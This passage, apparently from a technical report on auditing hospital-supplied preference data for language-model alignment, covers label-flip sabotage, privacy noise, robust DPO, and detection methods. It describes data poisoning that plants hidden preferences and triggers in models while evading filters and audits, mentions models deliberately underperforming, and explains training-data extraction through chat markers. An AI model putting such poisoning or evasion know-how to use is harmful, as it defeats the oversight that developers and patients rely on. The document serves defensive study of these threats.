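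The proof is still useful because it stops the hospital from switching datasets after an audit of the labels. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the trainer first commits to the data and the weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can later request any calculation on the committed data, along with a proof that the answer is correct. A developer could ask how many labels conflict with the checking model's output, and the hospital would have to answer 2,900.

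With a checking model of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, proving such an answer for all of one hospital's pairs would take between 9 and 14 days. This assumes that each pair contains two sequences of about 500 tokens and that hiding the text takes as long as hiding the weights did for Liang and colleagues. A random sample of 1,000 pairs would take about a day, and the affected hospital's rate would still be, on average, nearly three standard errors above 25%.

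## What privacy noise costs in detection

A proof that 2,900 labels conflict with the checking model's output hides the records but reveals the exact count, and exact counts can expose individual patients if a hospital releases them repeatedly. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise. How much the noise weakens detection depends mostly on where it is added. Local differential privacy adds noise to each label before anyone collects it. Under central differential privacy, a trusted party calculates the result from the true labels and adds noise once. In the twenty-hospital example, central noise has almost no effect on detection, while local noise can hide all 800 flipped labels.

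### Noise on every label

The classic local method is randomized response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys with sensitive questions. Applied to preference pairs, it keeps each label with probability

p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and reverses it otherwise. When ε is 1, it keeps 73% of the labels and reverses 27%. A reported "A" has probability p if the true label is A and 1 − p if it is B. The ratio between the two is e^ε, exactly what differential privacy allows.

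Randomized response protects a labeler's choice of answer but not the text of the prompt and responses, so it suits preference data in which only the labels are private. A hospital's prompts are usually private too, so the hospital would still have to run the checking model itself.

The reversals pull every disagreement rate toward 50%. If the checking model disputes a share r of the true labels, it disputes this share of the noisy ones:

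q = (1 − p) + (2p − 1) · r

Solving for r gives the estimate

r = c(ε) · (q − (1 − p)), where c(ε) = 1 / (2p − 1) = (e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1)

The rescaling makes the estimate correct on average, but it multiplies the random error by c(ε), which is 2.2 when ε is 1, 4.1 when ε is 0.5 and 20 when ε is 0.1.

The table shows how many of each hospital's 10,000 labels the checking model would flag as wrong. The last two columns give the gap between the affected hospital and an honest one, in standard errors. The first of these includes only variation from chance and privacy noise, and the second also assumes that honest hospitals' true rates vary by two percentage points.

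| ε | Labels reversed | Honest hospital | Affected hospital | Gap | Gap with honest variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0% | 2,500 | 2,900 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 27% | 3,845 | 4,030 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 4,388 | 4,486 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 48% | 4,875 | 4,895 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

At an ε of 0.5, there is about a 37% chance that at least one of the nineteen honest hospitals looks as bad as the affected one. More data helps only slowly, and to get back to 9.2 standard errors, each hospital would need about 59,000 pairs at an ε of 1, 219,000 at 0.5 and 5.3 million at 0.1.

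In the last column, where honest hospitals differ by two points, the affected hospital's rate is weak evidence even without noise, and an ε of 1 weakens it only a little further. Comparing annotators within a hospital still works. If one person labeled 1,000 pairs and flipped 800 of them, that person's rate would be 12 standard errors above their colleagues' at an ε of 1, 6 at 0.5, and only 1.3 at 0.1.

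Smaller attacks quickly become harder to detect as noise increases. Suppose an auditor investigates any hospital whose rate is three standard errors too high, and honest hospitals are otherwise alike. Without noise, a single hospital needs about 260 flips to reach that level on average. With noise, it needs 630 flips at an ε of 1, 1,200 at 0.5 and 6,000 at 0.1. An auditor who wants to catch a few hundred coordinated flips therefore can't rely on randomized response with a strict privacy budget.

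### Noise on the total

If the hospital counts the disputed labels itself, it needs to add noise only to the count. As in the private quality reports, this noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.4 when ε is 1, far below the affected hospital's 400 extra disagreements. With the same ε, randomized response gives the estimated count a noise standard deviation of 96, nearly 70 times as much, because the noise from 10,000 separate random reversals adds up.

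With central noise, the affected hospital stands out by 9.2 standard errors at an ε of 1 and by 8.8 at an ε of 0.1. At 0.01, where the noise has a standard deviation of 141, the gap is still 2.7 standard errors, which is larger than the gap under randomized response at 0.5. A hospital could therefore divide a total privacy budget of 1 equally among a hundred counts, giving each an ε of 0.01, and still show an auditor that something was wrong.

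Central noise requires someone to hold the true labels. For a count at a single hospital, the hospital already has them. For a result that combines data from several hospitals, secure aggregation or an enclave can replace a trusted collector. None of this stops a malicious hospital from reporting a false count.

### One bad label and eight hundred

Central noise barely affects the count, but it hides which labels are bad. Suppose a hospital wants to release a list of suspicious pairs under differential privacy. Take two versions of its dataset that differ only in whether one particular label is correct or flipped. By definition,

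P(the list includes the pair if flipped) ≤ e^ε · P(the list includes it if correct)

If ε is 1 and the list includes 1% of correct labels, it can include at most 2.7% of flipped ones. At the affected hospital, the list would then include about 92 correct labels and at most 22 of the 800 flipped ones. A better checking model can't raise this limit, because it follows from the definition of differential privacy.

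*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding limit on what an observer can infer. A private output can change the odds on any one label by at most a factor of e^ε. If a developer knows that 8% of a hospital's labels are flipped, a report with an ε of 1 can make it at most 19% confident that a particular label is flipped.

Randomized response stays well within this limit. Without it, the checking model flags 75% of flipped labels and 25% of correct ones. With randomized response at an ε of 1, the figures are 62% and 38%, and at an ε of 0.1 they are 51% and 49%.

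The limit applies only to what leaves the hospital. The hospital's staff, or an auditor working there, can still read the full list and remove the bad pairs. Privacy noise therefore makes it harder for the developer to identify the wrong labels, but not for the hospital to correct them.

Large groups of records get less protection than single records. Flipping one label changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, so flipping k labels changes it by at most a factor of e^(kε). With an ε of 0.1 and a 1% false alarm rate, the chance of detecting a group is at most 2.7% for 10 flips and 55% for 40, but it can exceed 99% for 50. For 800 flips, there is no meaningful limit.

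A high limit doesn't guarantee detection. Ordinary variation in the count would hide 50 flips at one hospital even without any privacy noise.

### Altered messages carry more weight

Local privacy also makes a dataset easier to manipulate, as Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019) explain in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*. Each noisy message depends only slightly on the true data, so the collector has to magnify small differences between messages. This also magnifies the effect of any message that someone alters after the noise is added.

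Suppose the annotators at a hospital preferred the longer response in 60% of 10,000 pairs, and someone changes 800 messages from "shorter" to "longer". Without noise, the estimate rises to 68%. With randomized response, changing the messages after randomization raises the estimate to 77% when ε is 1, 93% when ε is 0.5, and an impossible 220% when ε is 0.1. If that person instead changes 800 labels before the program randomizes them, the estimate rises by only eight points on average, whatever ε is.

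A saboteur can use the same magnification to hide. Without noise, an employee would have to alter 400 results to conceal the affected hospital's 400 extra disagreements. After randomized response, changing 185 messages from "disagree" to "agree" is enough at an ε of 1, as is changing 98 at an ε of 0.5 or 20 at an ε of 0.1.

Other local methods can't avoid the problem. Cheu, Smith and Ullman prove this for every non-interactive protocol, meaning one in which the collector can't adapt its questions to earlier answers. If participants each hold one yes-or-no value and an attacker controls m of n participants, the collector can't rule out errors of the order of

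(1/ε) · (1/√n + m/n)

The 1/√n term comes from the privacy noise and the m/n term from the attack. With 10,000 messages, the attack therefore starts to do more damage than the noise when roughly 100 are altered.

Questions with many possible answers are even more vulnerable. If each participant reports one of d categories, an attacker can distort the overall distribution by about √d/ε times the share of participants they control. For a histogram of 100 medical specialties with an ε of 0.5, an attacker who controls very roughly 5% of the messages could make the result useless. Cheu and colleagues also found that popular protocols differ greatly in how well they resist manipulation, even when they are equally accurate without an attack.

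They recommend either checking that participants randomize their data, for instance with software attestation, or using cryptography to get the effect of central noise without a trusted collector. A hospital that needs local noise could add it inside an enclave and commit to the noisy labels immediately, so nobody can alter them afterwards.

### Flips before and after the noise

The order also matters when a developer trains on the noisy labels. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, study RLHF and DPO on labels that have gone through randomized response. They write each noisy label z as 1 or 0, depending on which response it favours, and replace it in the training loss with

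c(ε) · (z − (1 − p))

When ε is 1, the correction turns a noisy label of 1 into 1.58 and a noisy label of 0 into −0.58. If the true label is 1, the corrected value is 1.58 with probability 73% and −0.58 with probability 27%. These average to 1, so the model learns from the right label on average. But while flipping a label before the noise is added shifts the average corrected value by only 1, flipping it afterward shifts the corrected value by 2.16, or by 20 when ε is 0.1.

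This difference carries over to their bounds on how far the trained model can fall short of the best one. For RLHF, if the pairs cover every direction in the feature space well, the bounds are:

Flips before the noise: C · (α + c(ε) · √(ln(1/δ)/n))

Flips after the noise: C · (c(ε) · α + c(ε) · √(ln(1/δ)/n))

Here α is the share of labels that an attacker changes, n is the number of pairs, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and C depends on the data and the size of the rewards. More data shrinks the square-root term but not the damage from the flips. In the pool of 200,000 pairs with an ε of 0.1, 800 flips made after the noise is added contribute as much to the bound as about 16,000 made before. The bounds for DPO, and for RLHF with weaker coverage, have the same extra factor but contain √α instead of α.

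The theory assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that rewards, or the logarithms of the model's probabilities up to a constant, are weighted sums of fixed features. The attacker may look at the data before choosing which labels to change, but can't change the text. Language models don't meet the fixed-feature assumption, so Zhou and colleagues also ran a test with GPT2-large, an older and fairly small model.

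They used GPT-4o to write 1,697 pairs of answers about financial decisions, in which the preferred answer was always the low-risk one. They then added the noise and changed 10% of the labels, in either order. A larger model judged how often the trained model's answers beat those of a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five runs.

| ε | Flips before the noise | Flips after the noise |
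|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.6% ± 5.1 | 65.4% ± 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 64.4% ± 2.8 | 58.6% ± 2.6 |

The gap at an ε of 1 is smaller than the standard deviations, so the result at 0.5 is more convincing. Both gaps arise because the attack sets randomly chosen labels to the wrong answer, and noise added afterwards corrects 27% of them at an ε of 1 and 38% at 0.5. The share of wrong labels is therefore higher when the attack comes last than when the noise does, at 34% rather than 32% for an ε of 1 and 44% rather than 40% for 0.5.

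The test therefore measures the advantage of having the last word, with random flips rather than the carefully chosen ones that the theory allows.

Zhou and colleagues prove only upper limits on the damage from privacy noise. They conjecture that the extra factor c(ε) is unavoidable when the data has good coverage, because it is unavoidable in simpler estimation problems. They suspect that a better analysis could reduce the factor to √c(ε) when the data lacks good coverage.

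### Is privacy at odds with robustness?

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, ask what happens when participants hold whole datasets and train a model through a server they don't trust. The server is honest but curious, so each participant adds noise to everything it sends. Up to f of the n participants may be malicious. Each holds m records, the model has d weights, and G measures how much the honest participants' data differs. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error is at least

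d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · G²

The term with d is the loss of accuracy from privacy alone, and the term with G is the loss from tolerating malicious participants alone. The middle term is an extra loss from requiring both, so the developer faces a trilemma and can't have strong privacy, robustness and full accuracy at once.

If twenty hospitals hold 10,000 pairs each, one of them is malicious and ε is 0.01, the term for the conflict between privacy and robustness is only about 0.000005. For a reward model whose last step has 4,096 weights, the term for privacy alone is about 0.02, and the term for differences between honest hospitals is about 0.05 · G². For an adapter with 3.41 million weights, the privacy term rises to 17 and the other two stay the same. Model size and differences between honest hospitals therefore matter far more than the conflict between privacy and robustness.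 The conflict is most severe when each participant holds a single record, because m is then 1 and the guarantee becomes local differential privacy.

The proof is about estimating an average and covers only small ε, up to about 0.013 for these twenty hospitals. Allouah and colleagues also give a training method that matches the limit up to logarithmic factors, but only for losses with a single, well-defined minimum, which the losses of language models don't have.

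Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that privacy and robustness support each other when the server is trusted, as Georgiev and Hopkins, and Hopkins and colleagues, showed in 2022. In that setting, a private method can be turned into a robust one, and vice versa.

A private method's robustness follows from the group limit alone. Suppose a method with an ε of 0.01 gives a badly wrong answer on clean data once in 100,000 runs. Altering 800 records can raise that probability by at most a factor of e^8, or about 3,000, so the method still avoids a badly wrong answer at least 97% of the time.

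A robust method can also be turned into a differentially private one. The new method scores each possible answer by the number of records someone would have to change before the robust method produced it. It then picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to e^(−ε · score/2). Changing one record changes any score by at most 1, so the choice is differentially private. Because the original method is robust, answers far from the truth have high scores and are rarely picked. Calculating the scores can take a lot of computation.

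The two sets of results are consistent because they differ in who sees the true records. A hospital that checks its own data is a trusted party for those records and can have both properties with little loss. The properties conflict when the hospital has to add noise before anyone compares its data with other hospitals' data.

### Training that tolerates flips

A developer who can't find the bad labels can try to make training less sensitive to them. rDPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, corrects the DPO loss for a known rate of random flips. Zhou and colleagues show that it is the same as their own correction, with the flip rate in place of 1 − p. In their GPT2-large test with privacy noise but no attack, rDPO won 65.8% of comparisons at an ε of 0.5, while ordinary DPO won 60.4%. At an ε of 0.1, rDPO won 59.0% and ordinary DPO won 55.4%. The standard deviations were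 as high as 5.6 points, so the advantage is plausible but not certain.

rDPO suits privacy noise because the hospital knows exactly how often randomized response reverses a label. It does little against sabotage. Correcting for a flip rate of 0.4% would change the labels in the invented pool by less than 1%, and it would treat all pairs alike even though the flips are all at one hospital. Against an attacker who chooses the flips, Zhou and colleagues' bound for rDPO includes an error that more data doesn't remove.

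Yang, Xu and Lai, who had earlier calculated the fewest label flips needed to attack DPO, published a defence in October 2026, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They again assume that a response's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. The possible impact of a flip then depends only on how far apart the two responses' features are, not on which response the label favours. A hospital can therefore rank its pairs by possible impact without using the labels or spending any privacy budget on them.

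The method has two versions. Hard trimming removes the K pairs with the highest impact, where K is the largest number of flips the developer expects. Soft trimming keeps these pairs but gives them less weight. Both versions limit how much damage any K flips could do, without identifying which labels were flipped.

The main tests used 160,000 public preference pairs and a simple model built on text embeddings. The table shows the trained model's distance from one trained with standard DPO on clean labels.

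| Labels flipped | Standard DPO | Hard trimming | Soft trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30% with the highest impact | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| A random 30% | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.037 |
| None, but K set to 30% | 0 | 0.018 | 0.007 |

The top row is the easiest case for hard trimming, because the method removes exactly the pairs that the attacker flipped. Trimming barely helps against random flips. The bottom row shows how much the defense worsens results when there is no attack.

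A more realistic attacker chose flips that steered the model toward a particular target. Against this attack, trimming alone left the weights slightly further from the clean model's than standard DPO did. Trimming helped only when combined with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty alone gave a distance of 0.130, and adding hard trimming reduced it to 0.118. Yang and colleagues report that with fewer flips, the defence can distort the model more than the attack does. With only 0.4% of labels flipped, as in the invented pool, a developer might do better without the defence.

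### Private alignment training

Two methods from 2026 add the privacy noise during training. Jiang and colleagues' method, PrivDPO, protects only the label and assumes that the text is public. In DPO, each pair pushes the model along a direction that depends only on the text. The strength of the push, ψ, is the probability that the model currently gives to the rejected response being the better one. Reversing the label changes ψ to ψ − 1 along the same direction, so it is enough to add noise to this one number. PrivDPO replaces it with

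- ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1)
- ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), otherwise

The average is exactly ψ. Jiang and colleagues tested the method by training models for one pass through Anthropic's public preference data. The table shows how often the models favoured the response that people preferred.

| | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 62.5% | 64.8% | 66.2% |
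| PrivDPO, ε = 1 | 59.8% | 63.6% | 64.9% |
| Randomized response, ε = 1 | 58.8% | 60.3% | 62.7% |
| PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 | 56.9% | 59.4% | 61.1% |
| Randomized response, ε = 0.5 | 54.6% | 58.6% | 59.0% |

With a 32-billion-parameter model and an ε of 0.5, PrivDPO reached 65.2% and randomized response 55.5%. But this version of randomized response trains on the noisy labels without correcting them. With Zhou and colleagues' correction, the two methods are the same. When ε is 1, PrivDPO turns ψ into ψ + 0.58 with probability 73% and into ψ − 1.58 with probability 27%. Training on corrected labels of 1.58 and −0.58 gives the same two values with the same probabilities. The gains in the table therefore come from the correction. A developer could get the same gains from labels that someone else had already randomized, whereas PrivDPO as described needs the true labels during training.

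PrivDPO doesn't protect against sabotage. Because the noise averages out, coordinated label flips shift the model just as much on average as they would without it. The noise does make it harder to recover labels from the finished model. Jiang and colleagues measured how much better an attacker could guess the labels of training pairs than those of new pairs, after allowing for what the original model already revealed. The advantage was 9.8 percentage points for ordinary DPO and close to zero for PrivDPO with an ε of 0.5. An auditor using the same method to look for individual flipped labels would also find very little.

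Hospitals usually need to protect the text as well. The standard method is DP-SGD, which limits the size of each record's gradient and adds noise to every weight. When Jiang and colleagues applied it to DPO with a weak privacy guarantee (ε = 16), the Qwen model's accuracy was 55%, compared with 64% without privacy, and training took six times as long.

*PrivMedChat* (Bhujel, 2026) used DP-SGD in all three stages of RLHF on conversations between patients and doctors, with a total ε between 1 and 7. On PubMedQA's questions about medical research, the private models answered 53.6 to 55.2% correctly. The original Llama 3 8B model scored 55.4%, and the same training without privacy raised that to 63.6%. The private models answered "yes" to most questions. At an ε of 1, their accuracy was 97% when the correct answer was "yes" but only 5% when it was "no".

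Other results were better. Three language models acting as judges gave the private model with an ε of 7 an overall score of 2.86, compared with 2.40 for supervised fine-tuning without privacy. They didn't rate RLHF without privacy, so the scores don't show how much the noise reduced quality. Bhujel also built the preference pairs without human judgments, using the doctor's real answer as the preferred response and having a language model, instructed to answer as a non-expert, write the rejected one. Physicians' comparisons of two plausible answers give a weaker signal, which the same noise would probably obscure more easily.

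## Signs of bad data in the trained model

Suppose all twenty hospitals pass every check. Their labels mostly agree with the checking model's, an auditor has read a sample, and a proof shows that training used the audited data. The trained model could still have learned something nobody intended, because a harmful pattern can be spread across thousands of records that each look normal. The developer then has only the trained model left to examine.

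### Demonstrations that look harmless

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) created such a pattern in demonstrations. A "teacher" model with a hidden bias in favour of a target (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom) gave very short answers to ordinary prompts. The researchers removed answers that seemed to refer to the target and trained other models, the "students", on the rest, which appeared to teach only brevity. For example, one answer converted 15 degrees Celsius to "59°".

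The researchers then asked each student 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite country". The table shows how often the students named the target when Gemma 3 was the teacher.

| Target | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini | Gemma 3 12B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 80% | 66% | 62% | 42% |
| Reagan | 84% | 76% | 92% | 74% |
| Stalin | 16% | 65% | 18% | 2% |
| United Kingdom | 44% | 46% | 34% | 10% |

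The average was 51%, compared with 0.25% after training on answers from the same teacher without the hidden preference. With GPT-4.1 as the teacher, the average was 37%. Tests on three more students gave equally uneven results. Qwen3 14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Catholicism 12%, while Gemma 4 12B named Reagan 6% of the time and Catholicism 38%. A developer therefore can't assume that data is safe for one model just because another model trained on it without harm.

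Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences that work on the data alone, including a control that removed a random tenth of the examples. The best-informed judge, a language model told the target and how the attack worked, flagged only 1.4 to 5.8% of the poisoned examples, and the student models trained on the rest still named the target 48% of the time. Similar judges had caught every bad example in five other attacks. Paraphrasing every answer with another model lowered the average to 36%. A classifier trained on poisoned examples stopped the preference for Stalin in GPT-4.1 Mini, but not the other three preferences.

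Most of these datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, so we can learn little from them about small contaminations. When clean answers were mixed in, the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. For example, 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues found that the number is what matters for backdoors, which fits the idea that broad changes in behaviour depend on the share of bad data. One hospital supplies only 5% of the hypothetical pool, and nobody has shown that a hidden preference would survive that much dilution. The risk is greater if all twenty hospitals get their responses from the same compromised model.

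The experiments covered only short answers and demonstrations, not preference pairs. Draganov and colleagues didn't formally test whether human reviewers could spot the pattern.

### Subliminal learning

Phantom Transfer grew out of subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers, then train a second copy of the model on the remaining lists. After this training, the copy names cats more often when asked for its favourite animal. Clarke and colleagues used similar lists to make a model answer in German.

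The original effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, always with the same instruction at the start of the prompt. With that instruction, the trained model mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers, compared with 9% before training. Without it, the figure never rose above about 13%. The effect also depended on the size of the adapter and disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights.

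In the number experiments, a Qwen model learned almost nothing from lists that GPT-4o wrote. Phantom Transfer, however, works across model families, so it can't require the teacher and student to start from the same weights. Draganov and colleagues suspect that during pretraining, different models learn similar associations between certain wordings and the target.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the original effect occurs because the teacher's instruction acts like a steering vector and the student learns the same direction. A steering vector is a fixed direction that researchers add to a model's activations, the internal numbers it uses to represent text. But when Draganov and colleagues steered a teacher this way, its data usually had a weaker effect than Phantom Transfer, even though the text openly favoured the target. It is hard to design a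 filter that removes the features carrying the preference until someone identifies them.

### Finding the subject of the training data

A developer can look for a hidden pattern by comparing the model before and after training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) do this in three steps:

1. They run both models on 10,000 pieces of random web text and record the activations halfway through the network for the first five tokens.
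2. At each of the five positions, they subtract the original model's activations from the trained model's and average the result over all the texts.
3. They translate the average difference into words. One way is to insert it into a simple prompt and see which tokens the model predicts. Another is to add a multiple of it to the activations while the trained model writes, which exaggerates what the model learned.

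In one comparison, a model trained on false facts about baking answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a method for baking cakes. The auditor doesn't need access to the training data for this comparison and, unlike in property attestation, doesn't need to name a property in advance.

Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 models trained on narrow subjects, such as bad medical advice. Agents based on GPT-5 had to work out what each model had learned. Some agents saw the activation results, and others could only prompt the two models.

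| What the agent could use | Found the broad subject | Found most of the details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation results only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts only | 39% | 1% |

One of the 33 models had learned a strong preference for cats from lists of numbers, although its training data never mentioned cats. The agent discovered the preference from the activation results alone.

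The researchers think the signal is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns the same subject, a model can reduce its training loss by representing that subject all the time. Adding unrelated web text equal to a tenth of the original training data weakened the signal considerably. When the two amounts were equal, the agents no longer reliably identified even the broad subject. Training on broad chat data produced little or no signal.

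A pattern in one hospital's data would be hard to find in a model trained on all the hospitals' data. The developer could instead train a small adapter on each hospital's data and compare the adapters, though nobody has tested this. All the adapters would show that the data concerns medicine, so the auditor would look for words that stand out in only one hospital's adapter.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, found a stronger signal in the models' outputs. A language model gives every possible next token a score. For each position in a set of web texts, they calculate

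change in a token's score = score in the trained model − score in the original model

The method then counts how often each token is among those whose scores rose the most. It beat the activation method at every mixture tested, including the one with twice as much unrelated text as training data. On models with deliberately planted biases, it found words related to more than a third of the biases. It needs only the token scores, so an auditor could use it without seeing the weights.

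Results for demonstrations may not carry over to preference pairs. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) planted unusual behaviours in models by several methods, including flipping labels in a real DPO dataset. The training method strongly affected how easily interpretability tools could detect a behaviour.

### Questioning the model

Draganov and colleagues also audited their poisoned models by talking to them. They used Petri, an automated tool in which one language model questions the suspect model and another scores the conversation. Separately, they asked direct questions, such as "Who or what is your loyalty towards?", and had GPT-5 judge whether anything seemed wrong.

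The audit covered models with a constant preference for Reagan and models with a trigger, which made them favour Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentioned Reagan. Half of the training data for the models with a trigger was clean. Petri's scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means the model needs more attention.

| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini | Gemma 3 | OLMo 2 | Unpoisoned Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
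| Petri, no trigger | 6.5 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 7.8 | 6.4 |
| Petri, with trigger | 6.2 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| Direct questions, no trigger | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Direct questions, with trigger | 20% | 10% | 80% | 0% | 10% |

Petri barely distinguished the poisoned models from the unpoisoned one. Direct questions always raised an alarm about the models without a trigger, but GPT-5's explanations seldom identified the cause. They mentioned Reagan in 40% of cases for GPT-4.1, in 30% for Gemma 3 and in none for the other two. For the models with a trigger, only Gemma 3 clearly stood out, and no explanation mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. At a false alarm rate of 30%, a developer who questioned twenty harmless models, one for each hospital, would suspect about six of them.

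People find such audits difficult too. Kocher and colleagues describe a contest in which teams searched a model for the effects of 52 planted biases, and some teams failed even after tens of hours of work. In another contest, auditors tried to recognise models that deliberately performed badly on certain tasks, and classified only one of five correctly.

### Training without one hospital

It is easier to notice a change in behaviour with a clean model for comparison. A developer can get something close to one by training on all twenty hospitals, training again without one of them, and giving both models the same test. A practical version has four steps:

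1. Before training, the developer fixes a test set labeled by physicians from outside the twenty hospitals. It includes ordinary cases, dangerous ones such as urgent messages, and prompts written in each hospital's usual format.
2. The developer trains the full model several times with different random seeds, to see how much the scores vary by chance.
3. The developer trains twenty more models with the same settings, each without a different hospital.
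4. If leaving out a hospital changes the scores by more than chance would, an auditor examines that hospital's data.

*Phantom Transfer* suggests that even a general test can help. GPT-4.1 Mini averaged 29% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, after training on poisoned data generated by Gemma 3, compared with 56% after training on the clean version. When GPT-4.1 generated the data, the drop was smaller, from 70% to about 60%. A developer who knew nothing about the attack's target could have noticed either drop, although a hospital that supplied only 5% of the data would probably have a much weaker effect.

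Small models need a manageable amount of computing. Draganov and colleagues needed about an hour on one Nvidia H100 chip to train an adapter on their open models. The invented pool contains about eight times as many responses as their full dataset, so twenty runs might take 160 hours, or several times that with responses of normal length. If the full model already shows a bad behaviour, the developer can find the source faster by repeatedly leaving out half of the hospitals still suspected. If only one hospital is responsible, this takes at most five runs.

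If the test includes the trigger, the comparison can also catch behaviour that emerges only when a hospital's data is combined with clean data, as in Clarke and colleagues' experiment. Testing each hospital's data alone would miss this behaviour.

Random flips would still go unnoticed. Judging by the earlier experiment on Anthropic's public data, flipping 0.4% of the labels might lower accuracy by only about 0.04 points. If two hospitals use the same labeling firm and it makes the same mistakes for both, leaving out only one hospital's data may change little. An honest hospital can also have a large effect because it treats patients that the others don't, but the model should then do worse without its data.

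After the developer finds a bad behaviour, the hospital can look for the records that caused it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) traces unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples and tests its method by planting a small set of bad examples in clean data. The hospital could run such a method itself and show the highest-ranked records only to an auditor.

### What other people can learn from the model

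Retraining without a hospital can expose that hospital's data. Even if the hospitals use secure aggregation, the developer can recover a hospital's update by subtracting the first-round total without that hospital from the first-round total with it. Running the whole comparison in an enclave that releases only test scores would prevent this.

Anyone with a copy of the finished model can also extract training data from it. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo 2 13B only the markers that normally come before a user's message. The model then generated a message and an answer, often very close to a real training example. In one case, it reproduced a maths question almost exactly but changed some of the wrong answer options. Text matching scored the two versions as only 70% similar, while an embedding model scored their similarity at 0.99 out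 of 1. Barbero and colleagues estimate that text matching misses at least nine tenths of such copies.

Barbero and colleagues then trained the smaller OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 extracted examples. On seven of eight tests, it scored within five percentage points of a model trained on the original demonstrations. On the eighth, which measures how well a model follows instructions, it scored 50%, compared with 66% for the other model. They also extracted training questions, some word for word, from a model trained with reinforcement learning.

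A near copy with different details could reveal a trade secret of a company such as Abridge, but exact details pose a greater risk to patients. The examples that OLMo 2 reproduced most closely tended to resemble other training text, so unusual patient messages may be less likely to be reproduced, though this isn't guaranteed.

A different attack tests whether a known preference pair was in the training data. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, compare the trained model π with the starting model π₀:

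score = π(A)/π₀(A) − π(B)/π₀(B)

DPO trains a model to favour the preferred response over the rejected one, so pairs from the training data should score higher than new pairs. An attack that used this score to identify training pairs had an AUC of 0.93 against Mistral 7B trained with DPO on questions and answers from Stack Exchange. With RLHF the AUC was 0.52, barely better than guessing, because the language model learned from the pairs only through the reward model. On an easier task with film reviews, the attack did little better than chance even against DPO (0.56).

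More recent evidence is less alarming. *WildTrace* (2026) tried the same attack on OLMo 3 7B, which had undergone large-scale DPO, with limited success. A model trained on a few hospitals' data may still be more exposed, since Feng and colleagues' theory predicts a greater risk for smaller datasets. The attacker needs the full text of the pair, so the attack can't recover an unknown message, but it could confirm that a particular patient's message was used.

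Keeping the reward model secret doesn't fully protect the preference data it was trained on. Some services generate several answers and show the user the one that a reward model scores highest. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out that these choices gradually leak information about the preference data, and limits the leak by adding noise to the scores.

Training with differential privacy protects individual records more directly. In *Leaky Students* (2026), which studies models that learn from other models, training this way reduced the success of an attack of this kind to near chance, but the models also improved less.

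A developer can limit the exposure without adding noise by giving only the auditor access to the weights and token scores, ideally inside an enclave. Other users would get an ordinary chat service that adds the markers itself, which blocks the current form of the attack by Barbero and colleagues. Barbero and colleagues warn that an attacker might still be able to imitate the markers.
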